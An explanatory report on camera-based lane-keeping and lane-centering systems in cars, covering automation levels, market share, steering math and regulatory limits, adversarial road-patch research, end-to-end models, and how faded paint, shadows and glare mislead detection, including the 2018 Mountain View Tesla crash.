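# The Safety of Driver Assistance That Steers by Road Markings, Including Under Deliberate Manipulation

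## Driver assistance that follows road markings, and the argument that it is safe

Driver assistance that follows road markings uses a forward-facing camera in a passenger car to find the painted lines of a lane. Depending on the function, the car then alerts the driver, briefly corrects the steering, or steers continuously to stay in the middle of the lane. In every case, the person in the driver's seat remains the driver. Worn paint, shadows and awkward junctions sometimes cause errors in lane detection, and researchers have shown that people can cause such errors deliberately by altering the road. Manufacturers still sell these cars, and regulators still allow them, based on a safety argument that relies on more than the camera.

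### The functions, and who is driving

The functions differ mainly in how long they act. Lane departure warning only alerts the driver when the car nears or crosses a line. Lane keeping assistance steers briefly when the car is about to leave its lane. Automated lane centering steers continuously, on curves and straight road.

That difference determines how much harm a misread line can do. A warning system that misreads the road beeps for no reason or fails to warn the driver. Lane keeping assistance may tug the wheel once when it shouldn't, or fail to do so when the driver needs it. Lane centering follows the wrong path for as long as the error lasts.

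The industry relies on *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association SAE International, to define who is driving. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Only the lower levels matter for lane-following cars. At Level 1, the car takes sustained control of either steering or speed. At Level 2, called partial driving automation, it controls both at once. At both levels, the driver keeps watching the road and responds to what happens. From Level 3 up, the system performs the whole driving task while it is on.

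Lane centering alone therefore counts as Level 1. It becomes part of a Level 2 system when it runs with adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and a gap to the car ahead. Writers do not always follow this distinction. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a security study, calls lane centering itself a Level 2 technology. Warnings and lane keeping assistance fall outside SAE's scheme because they act only for a moment and leave the driver's job unchanged, though many tables list them as Level 0.

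The table below is based on *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) by PARTS, a partnership in which nine carmakers with about 80% of the US market share data with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The table's figures cover model year 2023 vehicles built by the end of July 2023.

| Function | What the car does | What the driver does | SAE level | Share of US vehicles |
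| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane departure warning | Alerts at the lane edge | Everything else | 0 | 92.5% |
| Lane keeping assistance | Steers briefly at the lane edge | Everything else | 0 | 86.3% |
| Automated lane centering | Steers continuously | Controls speed, watches, corrects | 1 | 53.9% |
| Lane centering with adaptive cruise control | Steers and controls speed | Watches, corrects | 2 | 33.8% |

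The levels describe what each party is supposed to do, which can differ from what happens. SAE says explicitly that a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it. According to the chart for the public in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), you are driving even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering. The statement that "the driver is responsible" therefore describes how the designers divided the work and is not evidence that anybody is watching.

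Taking both hands off the wheel does not change the level either. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the United States never formally prohibited hands-free driving, the UN regulation for advanced Level 2 systems allows it on highways with constant driver monitoring, and mainland China forbids it. Level 2 systems also differ in how they share the wheel. In a survey of 1,260 owners, described in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, the Ford and Nissan systems stayed on when the driver adjusted the steering within the lane, while General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stopped centering the car. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that insurers fund.)

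### How common they are

These features spread quickly. In model year 2015, by PARTS's count, 12.6% of vehicles had lane departure warning, 1.4% had lane keeping assistance, under 1% had lane centering and none had the Level 2 combination. Elsewhere, JATO, a car-market data firm, put Level 2 at 35% of new cars in 2025 across Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, up from 22% in 2022, with the United Kingdom alone at 48%. In China, an industry ministry official put it at 70.5% of passenger cars for the year to late July 2026 (唐, 2026, *L2级组合驾驶辅助功能乘用车渗透率达70.5%*). About half of those, 34.2% of the total, had a more advanced form that also follows a navigation route.

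These are shares of new cars, but the average American passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old, according to the National Safety Council, a US non-profit. The council cites an insurance-industry forecast that by 2029 about 54% of registered vehicles will have lane departure warning but only 24% will have adaptive cruise control with lane centering. IIHS (2024) noted that most drivers who have partial automation switch it on only occasionally, whereas drivers tend to leave warnings and emergency features on permanently.

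### Design conditions, and people who interfere

Makers design lane centering for an operational design domain, the limited set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. The domain can require certain road features. The ISO 14812 vocabulary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a system for controlled-access freeways in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction.

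An argument for safety depends heavily on the domain. Guidance from the University of York on autonomous vehicles divides this part of the argument into separate claims: the vehicle operates safely while the domain's conditions hold, it detects when they stop holding, and it then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a human. For a car that follows road markings, the second claim is the difficult one. Software can detect that it has found no lines, but detecting that it has found the wrong ones is much harder, because a confident mistake looks like normal operation in the system's own data. The driver of a Level 2 car may then get no request to take over.

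A system's attack surface is every point where someone could influence its input or behaviour. For most computers this means network connections, ports and the like, but for a lane-following car it includes the road, which anyone can reach. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often in a way people would overlook, to make a trained model produce the wrong output. Sato and colleagues designed one as a road patch printed with a pattern of grey dirt. The patch leaves the real lane lines visible and keeps the dirt darker than the lines, so a human still sees the same lane.

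Such a patch does not obviously take the car outside its design domain. Sato and colleagues checked the limitations that makers of popular lane centering systems list for their products and found no mention of dirty road patches. They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which the Chinese company Tencent used stickers to make a Tesla follow a false lane. That road had no lane lines, so they place the experiment outside the conditions for which lane centering is designed. A maker can fairly answer a failure by pointing to the manual only if the failure happened outside the design domain.

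### The argument as a chain

Put together from what makers, standards bodies and regulators rely on, the case for selling these cars has seven parts:

1. The camera finds the lane, on the roads and in the weather that the design domain covers.
2. The controller steers toward the middle of that lane, within limits that keep any single error small.
3. The driver watches, and corrects what the car gets wrong.
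4. Other safety features act when the driver does not. The main one is automatic emergency braking, which brakes by itself when it judges a collision imminent.
5. Makers and authorities test the car before sale.
6. Makers and authorities look for faults after sale and correct them.
7. Makers face legal liability for a dangerous system, so they have a reason to take care over everything above.

In the system that Sato and colleagues studied, the steering limit lets the controller change the steering angle by at most 0.25° per update, with 100 updates a second. If one misread image makes the controller call for a 90° turn, the wheel can move only 1.25° before the next image arrives, and at 45 mph the car shifts sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. A single bad image is therefore harmless, but an error that persists over many images in a row can push the car out of its lane, and a carefully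 designed patch is meant to cause such an error.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the US carmakers' association, describes the Level 2 driver as always ready to take control "with or without warning". This makes the driver's role demanding, because the driver has to notice the car's mistakes even when the system gives no warning.

The camera, the driver and the emergency features work as layers, so the argument for safety is that their failure rates multiply. In an invented example, if the car steers wrongly on one trip in 1,000, the driver misses one in 100 of those errors, and the other features then fail half the time, a crash follows on one trip in 200,000. But this calculation is valid only if each rate holds in the situation that the earlier failures have produced. If the steering error happens too fast for the driver to react, or happens while the driver is looking at a phone,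 the driver might miss half of the errors instead. The crash rate would then be one trip in 4,000, which is fifty times higher, even though the camera and brakes are the same.

There are reasons to expect such dependence. IIHS warns that partial automation can encourage a false sense of security and bore drivers until they tune out. A camera that is nearly always right would then make the driver a worse backup. SAE's model treats the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle as separate actors, but SAE concedes that in practice they may also share processors and code. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several safeguards because they share a component or an input.

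Several layers of protection failed within seconds in a crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* (2018) describes the crash using the preliminary report of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US crash investigator, and mentions no attacker. A Tesla Model X with Autopilot on was following another car at about 65 mph toward a point where the lanes split. Seven seconds before impact, it began to steer left, into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit. For the last six seconds, it did not detect the driver's hands on the wheel. No longer behind another car, it accelerated from 62 mph to about 71 mph and hit the barrier without emergency braking, killing the driver, Walter Huang.

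Testing, monitoring and liability cannot stop a crash that is two seconds away, but they can improve the layers in the car over months and years. Governments are still developing these measures. China, for instance, has a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems that takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Li, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*).

Liability looks like the most doubtful of the three. S&P Global's analysts say the industry prefers Level 2 to Level 3 partly because the driver remains responsible at Level 2, while the manufacturer becomes responsible at Level 3. High costs and weak demand matter too, and BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the 7 Series this year. But if makers prefer Level 2 partly because it exposes them to less liability, liability can hardly put as much pressure on them as the argument requires.

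### Three meanings of "safe to deploy"

People who disagree about whether these systems are safe are often using the word differently.

"Safe" can mean free of unreasonable risk. Every car carries some risk, so by this definition a car is safe if the remaining risk is acceptable, given how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what it would take to reduce it. The evidence comes from analysis of the design and from tests across the design domain. Deciding what counts as reasonable is a value judgement that somebody has to make.

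"Safe" can also mean fewer crashes than without the system. Testing that claim requires crash records and a fair comparison group, and the result can differ between functions that use the same camera. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports a 14% reduction in injury crashes for lane keeping assistance on General Motors vehicles. For partial automation, IIHS found little evidence in 2024 that it prevents such crashes.

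Security researchers, by contrast, call a system safe if it holds up against someone who wants it to fail. Average performance is of little use in judging this, because an attacker chooses the road, the hour and the pattern. One patch on the road that misleads the system is enough to show that the weakness exists, though not that anyone will ever lay one.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a fleet would have 1,000 injury crashes a year without lane assistance and has 860 with it, the same 14% reduction. Someone then lays a patch on one bend, and nearly every car that crosses it with the system on leaves its lane. Sato and colleagues found roughly this in simulations, where their patches succeeded in at least 97.5% of attempts against OpenPilot, a lane centering system with public code. If ten injury crashes follow before a road crew removes the patch, the year's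 total is 870. The fleet still has 13% fewer injury crashes than it would without lane assistance, even though the system fails the security test almost completely.

Neither number is enough to determine whether the risk in that fleet is unreasonable. That depends on how often people would lay such patches and how much it would have cost the maker to guard against them. The same is true of faults that nobody causes on purpose. If a system reduces crashes overall but steers toward the barrier at a recognisable kind of road split, a regulator can accept the overall result and still demand a fix.

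## How a camera image becomes a steering command

A lane centering system converts camera images into small movements of the steering wheel, many times a second. In the classic design, one piece of software finds the lane lines, another computes a path between them, and a third steers the car along that path. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) still described this design as the industry standard. Some newer systems replace most of it with an end-to-end driving model, which computes a driving path from camera images without a separate step for finding lane lines. The classic design is easier to understand, and newer systems still use its last step, which also limits how fast the wheel can turn.

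### Finding the lane lines

Sato and colleagues describe how OpenPilot 0.7.0, the December 2019 version they attacked, processes a camera image. The software first crops the image to the relevant area, roughly the road surface near the middle of the frame, which saves computation and makes the next step more accurate.

A neural network, a model that learns from examples, then processes 20 images a second, each 512 pixels wide and 256 high. For each image, it outputs three lines: the left lane line, the right lane line and a driving path that it predicts directly. Each line has 192 points, one per metre of road ahead. Every point has a sideways position and an uncertainty score, and every line has a confidence score, for a total of 1,155 numbers per image. The network also carries over 512 numbers from the previous image. Lane lines barely change in a twentieth of a second, so this memory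 steadies the output, but it can also carry an error forward.

The four main families of lane detector differ in how they represent a line. Sato and Chen place OpenPilot in the curve-fitting family and cite a reverse-engineering study that found that a Tesla Model S used segmentation. The table gives the accuracy of one representative model per family on TuSimple, a benchmark from a 2017 competition.

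| Family | How it represents a line | Strengths and weaknesses | Accuracy, all lines | Accuracy, own lane only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Segmentation | Labels every pixel as line or background | Accurate, but needs the most computation | 96.5% | 89% |
| Row-wise classification | Picks one pixel per line in each image row | Very fast, over 300 images a second | 95.9% | 87% |
| Curve fitting | Outputs the coefficients of a curve | Runs on a phone-like device, but less accurate and biased toward straight lines | 88.6% | 72% |
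| Anchor-based | Shifts the points of straight candidate lines sideways | Fast and accurate | 95.6% | 94% |

The last column comes from an earlier paper, *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021). Sato and Chen used 30 video clips and counted only the two lines of the car's own lane, which are the lines that lane centering needs. All four models scored lower.

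Even own-lane accuracy is a poor measure of how well a system will steer. The benchmark counts a point as correct if it falls within 20 pixels of the labelled position. A detector that places both lines 30 pixels too far outward would score zero, even though the midpoint between them would still be correct. The benchmark also weights near and distant points equally, although near points matter more for control.

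Sato and Chen simulated driving with each of four lane detectors and measured the largest lateral deviation, the sideways distance between the car and its intended path. They concluded that tuning detectors for benchmark scores may have made them worse at lane centering. The result is tentative because the sample is so small, but it is enough reason not to treat a high detection score as evidence that a car stays in its lane.

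Comma.ai, the company behind OpenPilot, checks its driving simulator with a network that misplaces lane lines by about 16 cm on average, according to *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025). For comparison, a car in the middle of a US highway lane has about 73 cm to spare on each side.

### Turning points into a path

The software next fits a smooth curve through the points of each line. OpenPilot 0.7.0 used a cubic polynomial:

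y(d) = c₀ + c₁d + c₂d² + c₃d³

Here d is the distance ahead of the car and y is the sideways position of the line, both in metres. The coefficient c₀ gives the line's position beside the car, and c₁ gives its slope relative to the car's heading. For a line nearly parallel to the car, 2c₂ is its curvature, or one divided by the bend's radius. The last coefficient, c₃, describes how the bend tightens or opens further ahead.

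The fit picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the points. There is a direct formula for them:

c = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀP

P is the list of sideways positions, and each row of V contains 1, d, d² and d³ for one point.

The desired path is the midline, which the software gets by averaging the coefficients of the two lines:

c_path = ½(c_left + c_right)

If the path is the midline between the two detected lane lines, misplacing one line by a metre moves the path by half a metre, and misplacing both by a metre in the same direction moves it by the full metre. OpenPilot 0.7.0 reduced this effect by blending the midline with a path that the network predicted directly, weighted by the uncertainty and confidence scores. Faint lines then count for less if the network gives them low confidence scores, but a clear line in the wrong place still gets a large weight.

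### Turning the path into a steering angle

The controller chooses a steering angle to keep the car on the path. One common method is feedback control, in which the controller measures how far the car is from the path and steers back in proportion, with extra terms for an error that persists and for one that is growing.

OpenPilot 0.7.0 used model predictive control. The controller simulated the car's motion a short time ahead, searched for the steering that would follow the path most closely within the car's physical limits, and applied the beginning of that plan. It repeated the calculation 50 milliseconds later with the next image.

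Predicting the motion requires a model of the car. Sato and colleagues used the kinematic bicycle model for their simulations, which treats the two front wheels as one and the two rear wheels as one, and ignores tyre slip. In this model, the relation between steering angle, speed and lateral acceleration is:

a = v² × tan(δ) / L

Here a is the lateral (sideways) acceleration, v is the speed, δ is the angle of the front wheels and L is the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles. A car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m travelling at 72 km/h (20 m/s) has to turn its front wheels only about 1.2° to reach a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s². If the steering wheel turns 15 times as far as the front wheels, a typical ratio, that is about 17° at the steering wheel. At 108 km/h, the same angle would produce more than twice the acceleration, because acceleration grows with the square of speed.

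This also shows how large a misreading has to be to matter. Suppose the road is straight, but the detector reports both lines bending left with c₂ = 0.00375. Twenty metres ahead, the reported path is then 1.5 m to the left of the true one. Its curvature is 0.0075 per metre, a radius of 133 m, and following it at 72 km/h requires a lateral acceleration of exactly 3 m/s².

Neither kind of controller can correct such a mistake, because both measure the car's error against the path they receive. They will correct for a gust of wind or a sloping road, but if the car follows a false path perfectly, they measure no error.

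### Why one misread image is harmless

The last step sends the steering angle to the car in small increments, at most 0.25° each in OpenPilot 0.7.0. Makers limit each increment partly because the steering hardware has a maximum speed and partly to keep the car stable.

Sato and colleagues' figure of 0.3 mm of sideways movement from one misread image at 45 mph follows from the bicycle model, if the limit refers to the steering wheel and the car is the one in the example above. The steering wheel can turn 1.25° before the next image, which turns the front wheels by 0.083°. At 45 mph, or 20.1 m/s, this gives a lateral acceleration of about 0.22 m/s². Over the 0.05 seconds until the next image, the car moves sideways by ½ × 0.22 × 0.05² = 0.00027 m, or 0.27 mm. This is a slight overestimate because it assumes the steering wheel turns the full 1.25° at once.

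The 0.3 mm covers only the time until the next image. By then the car is drifting sideways at about a centimetre per second, and the steering wheel has to turn back. If the next images are correct, the controller removes this drift long before anyone would notice.

The limit on each steering change protects much less against a run of errors than against a single one, because each change starts from the angle the last one reached. Fourteen misread images in a row take 0.7 seconds and can turn the steering wheel by 17.5°. At 72 km/h, that is enough to produce a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s².

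### How quickly a car can leave its lane

The same steering angle has more effect at higher speed, so limiting the angle alone does not determine how fast the car can move sideways. UN Regulation 79, the international rule on steering equipment, therefore limits the motion itself. For systems that continuously keep a passenger car in its lane, the maker must specify a maximum lateral acceleration of no more than 3 m/s². The regulation also limits lateral jerk, the rate at which lateral acceleration changes, to an average of 5 m/s³ over any half second. iTeh Standards' *Intelligent transport systems*, a summary of the ISO 11270 standard for lane keeping assistance, gives the same two numbers as example values.

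These limits make it possible to calculate the shortest time in which a persistent error could take a car out of its lane. Sato and colleagues use a highway lane 3.6 m wide and a Toyota RAV4 that is 2.13 m wide with its mirrors. A car in the middle of the lane has (3.6 − 2.13) / 2 = 0.735 m on each side before it touches a line. The calculation assumes that the road is straight, the car starts in the middle and parallel to the lines, and the system steers toward one side as hard as the limits allow, with jerk at a steady 5 m/s³.

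1. Lateral acceleration rises from zero and reaches 3 m/s² after 3 / 5 = 0.6 seconds. By then, the car is moving sideways at ½ × 5 × 0.6² = 0.9 m/s and has covered ⅙ × 5 × 0.6³ = 0.18 m.
2. The car has 0.735 − 0.18 = 0.555 m left. Acceleration now stays at 3 m/s², so the remaining time t satisfies 0.9t + ½ × 3 × t² = 0.555. The solution is t = 0.38 seconds.
3. The total is about 0.98 seconds. At 72 km/h, the car travels 19.6 m along the road in that time, a little over four car lengths.

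When the car touches the line, it is moving sideways at 2 m/s and pointing about 6° away from the lane's direction. A correction has to stop the sideways motion first, so it must begin well before 0.98 seconds to keep the car in the lane. Sato and colleagues use 2.5 seconds as a driver's average reaction time to a hazard.

The car takes the same time to reach the line at any speed, because both limits apply to its sideways motion, but it travels farther in that time at higher speeds. At 108 km/h, it covers 29 m. On a local road with lanes 2.7 m wide, the same car has only 0.285 m to spare and reaches the line in 0.7 seconds. Bends make little difference to the time. If the car is already turning left at 2 m/s² and the system wrongly steers right, the car touches the outer line after 0.96 seconds.

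The regulation permits a faster exit than this because its jerk limit is an average over half a second. A system could in principle jump to 2.5 m/s² at once, hold that for half a second and then go to 3 m/s², and the car would reach the line in 0.76 seconds. No real steering system moves instantly, so a car steering as hard as the rule allows would take between 0.76 and 0.98 seconds.

comma.ai's own figure points to the faster end of that range. Its documentation page *Safety* derives OpenPilot's lateral limits from ISO 11270 and says that they amount to 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation for a deviation of 1 m. With a steady jerk of 5 m/s³, a metre would take 1.1 seconds, whereas the half-second average allows it in 0.88.

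If regulators lowered the limit on lateral acceleration, a misled car would take longer to reach the line, but the system could not follow bends as tight. Regulation 79 lets a manufacturer specify a maximum as low as 0.5 m/s² for speeds between 60 and 100 km/h. With that maximum, a misled car would take about 1.8 seconds to reach the line, but at 72 km/h the system could not follow any bend with a radius below 800 m. With a maximum of 3 m/s², it could follow bends with a radius as small as 133 m at the same speed.

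GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020) records a proposal from some in the industry to let systems exceed the 3 m/s² limit by up to 40% for up to two seconds, so that they could handle unexpected changes in the radius of a bend. The Dutch expert opposed it, and its sponsors withdrew it. The higher limit would have barely changed the risk of leaving the lane. With a steady jerk of 5 m/s³, it would have cut the time a misled car takes to leave a lane of this width from 0.98 to 0.96 seconds, because the car spends most of that time below 3 m/s². The jerk limit has more influence on how quickly the car leaves the lane.

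### End-to-end models

OpenPilot has since dropped the classic pipeline piece by piece. In *Imitation Learning*, comma.ai's founder, geohot (2023), explained why the company, which called lanes its "original sin", wanted to get rid of lane lines. A sensor can measure a steering angle, but a lane line has no clear definition, so it is hard to say what the correct output is for a given image.

According to the release note *openpilot 0.11* (2026), comma.ai began shipping models in 2021 that steered without using lane lines. These were optional at first and became the default in July 2022. Until 2025, comma.ai still used predictive control in training, to turn the model's prediction of where a human would drive into a path the car could follow. The release note *openpilot 0.10* (2025) reports that comma.ai removed predictive control from steering altogether. The new model directly outputs a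 path that starts at the car's current position and converges on the middle of the lane.

This approach makes it hard to teach the model to recover from drifting toward the line, because recordings of good drivers contain few examples of it. A model that only imitates these recordings makes small errors that add up until the car is in a position the training data did not cover. The model therefore has to practise in a simulator, where its own steering determines the next image.

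comma.ai first built these images by shifting and warping recorded ones. Goff and colleagues explain that this worked only for small shifts, typically under 4 m, and left visible flaws. They then trained a "world model", a network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's movement. A version of it also supplies the correct steering for each moment. It knows where the recorded human driver ended up a few seconds later and predicts a path that leads back there. In version 0.11, comma.ai trained the driving model entirely on video and paths from such a world model.

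The resulting driving model consists of two networks. The first extracts features from each image. The second takes the features from the last two seconds and outputs a desired curvature and a desired forward acceleration. The model does not fit a lane curve or compute a midline.

Markings can still affect how this system steers. comma.ai trains the first network to predict lane lines, along with road edges, the vehicle ahead and the car's own future path. The predicted lines appear on the driver's screen and play no part in steering, but the second network steers using the same internal features that the first uses to predict them. Those features must contain information about the markings, and nothing in the design stops the second network from using it.

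Human drivers mostly stay between the lines, so the position of the paint is an excellent predictor of where a human would drive, and a model trained on human driving learns to rely on it. Goff and colleagues found that their models use whatever predicts the right answer, including cues that nobody intended. In the older simulator, the flaws in the warped images depended on how far the car had moved from its recorded position, and the model learned to steer by those flaws.

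An end-to-end model can therefore drive where there are no lines, which a pure midline system cannot do. geohot writes that OpenPilot could follow a dirt road by 2020. But false or misleading lines may still shift its path sideways.

The change also makes errors harder to trace. In the classic design, an engineer can compare the detected line with the real one and see which step failed. According to Sato and Chen, the industry kept to that design in 2022 for accountability and safety. In recent OpenPilot versions, the lines on the screen are a separate output, so the screen could show the lane correctly while the car steers out of it.

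Tesla also moved its Full Self-Driving software to an end-to-end network, starting with version 12 in 2024. Because Tesla's code is not public, OpenPilot is the better case for examining how such a change affects the role of road markings.

The steering limits apply whatever kind of model computes the path. OpenPilot's model outputs a desired curvature, which is multiplied by the square of the speed to give the lateral acceleration, as in the classic design. A separate safety layer then restricts what reaches the steering. According to comma.ai's *Safety* page, these limits are meant to prevent the car from changing course too quickly for the driver to react safely. By the company's figure, the car can still move a metre sideways in 0.9 seconds.

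## How worn paint, shadows and road layout mislead lane detection without an attacker

Limits on how fast the steering can change make a single misread image harmless, so ordinary road conditions matter only when they mislead the camera for a second or more. Many do. At 72 km/h, a car takes one second, or 20 images, to pass a tyre mark 20 metres long. Faded paint can last until a road crew repaints it, and the shadow of a guard rail can run beside a lane for hundreds of metres.

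### Lost, wrong and invented lines

Lane detection can lose a line, pick the wrong one, or report a line that does not exist.

The detector loses a line when the paint is missing or too faded to stand out from the road. Glare can hide even good paint. In *LanEvil*, a collection of simulated road scenes for testing lane detectors, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe how driving toward the sun washes out white and dashed lines, and how water left after heavy rain can reflect enough light to hide markings altogether. Raindrops on the windshield blur the image, and in dense traffic other vehicles cover the paint.

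Old lines left after roadworks can make lane detection pick the wrong line. Crews grind off or cover the old paint, but the strip they leave often stands out in low sun or on a wet road, so the detector finds two candidates for one lane edge. Picking an old line a metre to one side of the new one would shift the centre of the detected lane, and so the car's path, by half a metre. That is about two-thirds of the room the car has on either side in a highway lane. Road splits are harder still, because both candidates are genuine lane markings and the detector has to follow the correct branch.

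Lane detection mistakes tar seams, tyre marks and shadows for lane markings because they too can be long, thin and roughly parallel to the lane. Fences and streetlights cast long shadows when the sun is low. Railings are worse, according to Zhang and colleagues, because sunlight passing through them can form bright stripes on the road that match lane markings in colour and shape.

A lost line is usually the least dangerous of these errors, because it is the only one that the software can easily notice.

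### The crash at Mountain View

The preliminary findings on the crash that killed Walter Huang on March 23, 2018 did not establish how the road appeared to the car's sensors. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), describes the markings and reconstructs the last ten seconds from the car's data.

Huang was driving to work at 9:27 a.m., southbound on US Highway 101, in the second lane from the left. The leftmost lane was an exit to another highway. Where the two lanes parted, the solid line between them forked, enclosing a paved triangle that road engineers call a gore. It was 630 feet long and about 17.5 feet wide at its far end, where a crash cushion stood in front of a concrete barrier. The gore's left line was easy to see, but its right line, which was also the left edge of Huang's lane, was worn and faded along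 the first half.

Autopilot was on and set to 75 mph, and the Tesla was following another car at about 65 mph. At 5.9 seconds and about 560 feet before impact, Autopilot turned the steering wheel 5.6° to the left. (The preliminary account put the start of this movement at seven seconds.) With a wheelbase of about 3 m and a steering ratio of 15, the bicycle model gives a lateral acceleration of roughly 1.8 m/s². This is well under the 3 m/s² that UN Regulation 79 allows, so a limit on how hard the system may steer would not have kept the car in its lane.

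Two seconds later, the Tesla was driving down the gore, about centred between its two lines, as if the gore were a lane. The car ahead had stayed on the highway, so Autopilot no longer detected anything to follow and began accelerating from 61.9 mph. It gave no alert. The collision warning and emergency braking did not activate, because Tesla had designed them to recognise vehicles, not crash cushions. Huang did not brake or steer, and the car hit the cushion at 70.8 mph. A game was open in the foreground on his phone, and the NTSB concluded that it had most likely distracted him. The NTSB also named Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring as a contributing factor.

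Investigators could not establish exactly why Autopilot steered left. Tesla's engineers suspected that it had briefly lost track of the lane lines, or had found a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. The sun was shining toward the camera, 6° to the left of straight ahead. Investigators who drove the same stretch of road four days later noticed only minor glare and could see the lines, but they could not determine how the light had affected the camera's view. The NTSB attributed the steering to limitations of Autopilot's vision software.

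The triangular gore had none of the optional stripes that mark it as off limits, but NTSB found that their absence probably did not contribute to the crash. Tesla had told investigators that the software then in the car would have steered the same way even if the stripes had been there. This finding does not cover the faded edge line, which fits the explanation from Tesla's engineers well.

Autopilot had apparently made the same mistake before. In 15 days of data from Huang's morning drives, the NTSB found that the car had twice steered left in a similar way, on February 27 and March 19, both times apparently near this gore. Each time, Huang had his hands on the wheel and corrected the car within two seconds. On March 19 he texted a friend that Autopilot had almost made him hit the median "again".

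Human drivers had trouble there too. Vehicles had damaged the crash cushion at least 12 times since January 2006, and it needed more than twice as many repairs as any other left-exit cushion in the district. Eleven days before Huang's crash, a Toyota Prius struck it at over 75 mph, and the driver survived. The highway patrol did not report the damage. The state road agency noticed it eight days later but had not replaced the cushion when Huang hit it. The NTSB concluded that Huang would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

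Before drivers could enable the steering function, the car's screen displayed a warning not to use it where markings are "absent, faded, or ambiguous", so Tesla could say that this road was outside the system's design domain. But the software did not enforce that limit. It would switch on wherever it could detect lane markings, and it detected some on this road.

### Which conditions do the most harm

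One crash is little evidence of which conditions are worst in general. For LanEvil, Zhang and colleagues built 94 road scenes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They rendered scenes in a clean version and in versions with one of 14 types of added "illusion", such as a shadow or a tyre mark, at five levels of severity. The team trained five lane detectors on 40,000 clean images and tested them on 50,292 others, some clean and some altered. Because the road is the same in both versions, a drop in the score can be attributed to the illusion.

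Its successor, LanEvil++, appeared in July 2026. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added two newer detectors, for a total of seven. The table gives their average drop in percentage points, except in the last column, which comes from the 2024 work. In that work, the team ran one detector on 1,400 real photographs containing such illusions and on ordinary photographs of corresponding scenes.

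| Illusion | Examples | Accuracy, simulated | F1-score, simulated | Accuracy, real photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow | Fences, railings, wires, streetlights | −7.2 | −12.8 | −13.6 |
| Reflection | Sun, streetlights, vehicles | −6.9 | −13.4 | −12.8 |
| Obstruction | Vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians | −3.0 | −7.2 | −8.6 |
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | −2.6 | −3.9 | −7.5 |

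Accuracy is the same point-by-point score that the TuSimple benchmark uses. The F1-score counts whole lines, and a line counts as found if more than 85% of its points are correct. Missed lines and false detections both lower the F1-score, so it can't be used alone to tell which occurred.

Shadows reduced accuracy the most, and reflections reduced F1-score the most, but the two were close on both measures. In every category, the drops were larger on real photographs than in simulation. Some of that may come from other differences between the photographs, which did not show the same scene twice, but there is no sign that the simulator exaggerates the problem. The averages cover a wide range, from a 2.5-point loss of accuracy for the mildest illusions to a 19-point loss for the most severe.

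A detector's accuracy on clean images was a poor predictor of how much accuracy it would lose to illusions. GANet, the most accurate of the original five detectors on clean images, lost the most, falling from 88.1% to 80.6%. It was still more accurate with illusions than the other four were without them.

Neither benchmark includes faded paint or old lines left after roadworks, so they provide no figures for the conditions closest to those at Mountain View.

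Zhang and colleagues also ran OpenPilot through eight of the scenes in the simulator, five times each, with a speed limit of 45 mph. They counted a failure whenever the car moved more than 0.285 m sideways within 2.5 seconds. With road damage, the car failed when starting from 92% of the video frames they evaluated, and in the tyre-mark scene it ran into a wall. Road damage had the smallest effect on the detection scores, so this may be another case, like the one Sato and Chen found, where those scores don't predict how well a car steers.

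The 92% should be read with caution, because a shift of 0.285 m takes a car to the line on a narrow local road but leaves it well inside its lane on a highway. The main article also gives no OpenPilot failure rate for the same roads without illusions, so it is hard to tell how much of the deviation the road damage caused. The team made that comparison for LMDrive, a research system that drives using a combined vision and language model. Its failure rate rose from 11% on clean roads to 78% with illusions.

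On a model road, a small robot car using one of the lane detectors completed 80% of its runs without a collision under normal conditions and 22.5% with shadows or surface patches. The car chose between left, right and straight ahead once every half second, so its steering was far cruder than that of any production car.

### Tests of production cars

The newest of these road tests is *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025) by AAA, the American motoring organisation. Testers drove five 2024 models with Level 2 systems for 1,708 miles on highways around Los Angeles, mostly in heavy traffic, at an average of 21 mph. They recorded inadequate lane centering 151 times, or once every 11.3 miles, and had to intervene in 73% of those cases. Some cars drove off-centre, while others steered out of the lane toward other vehicles.

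The three systems that require hands on the wheel centred the car badly every 8.4 miles on average. The two hands-off systems, which work only on highways that their makers have mapped and approved, did so every 22.9 miles. They also prompted the driver to put hands back on the wheel every 5.5 miles, often where markings were worn or hard to see, or on faster curves. A system should do this at the edge of its design domain, but the two cars still centred badly 30 times in 689 miles.

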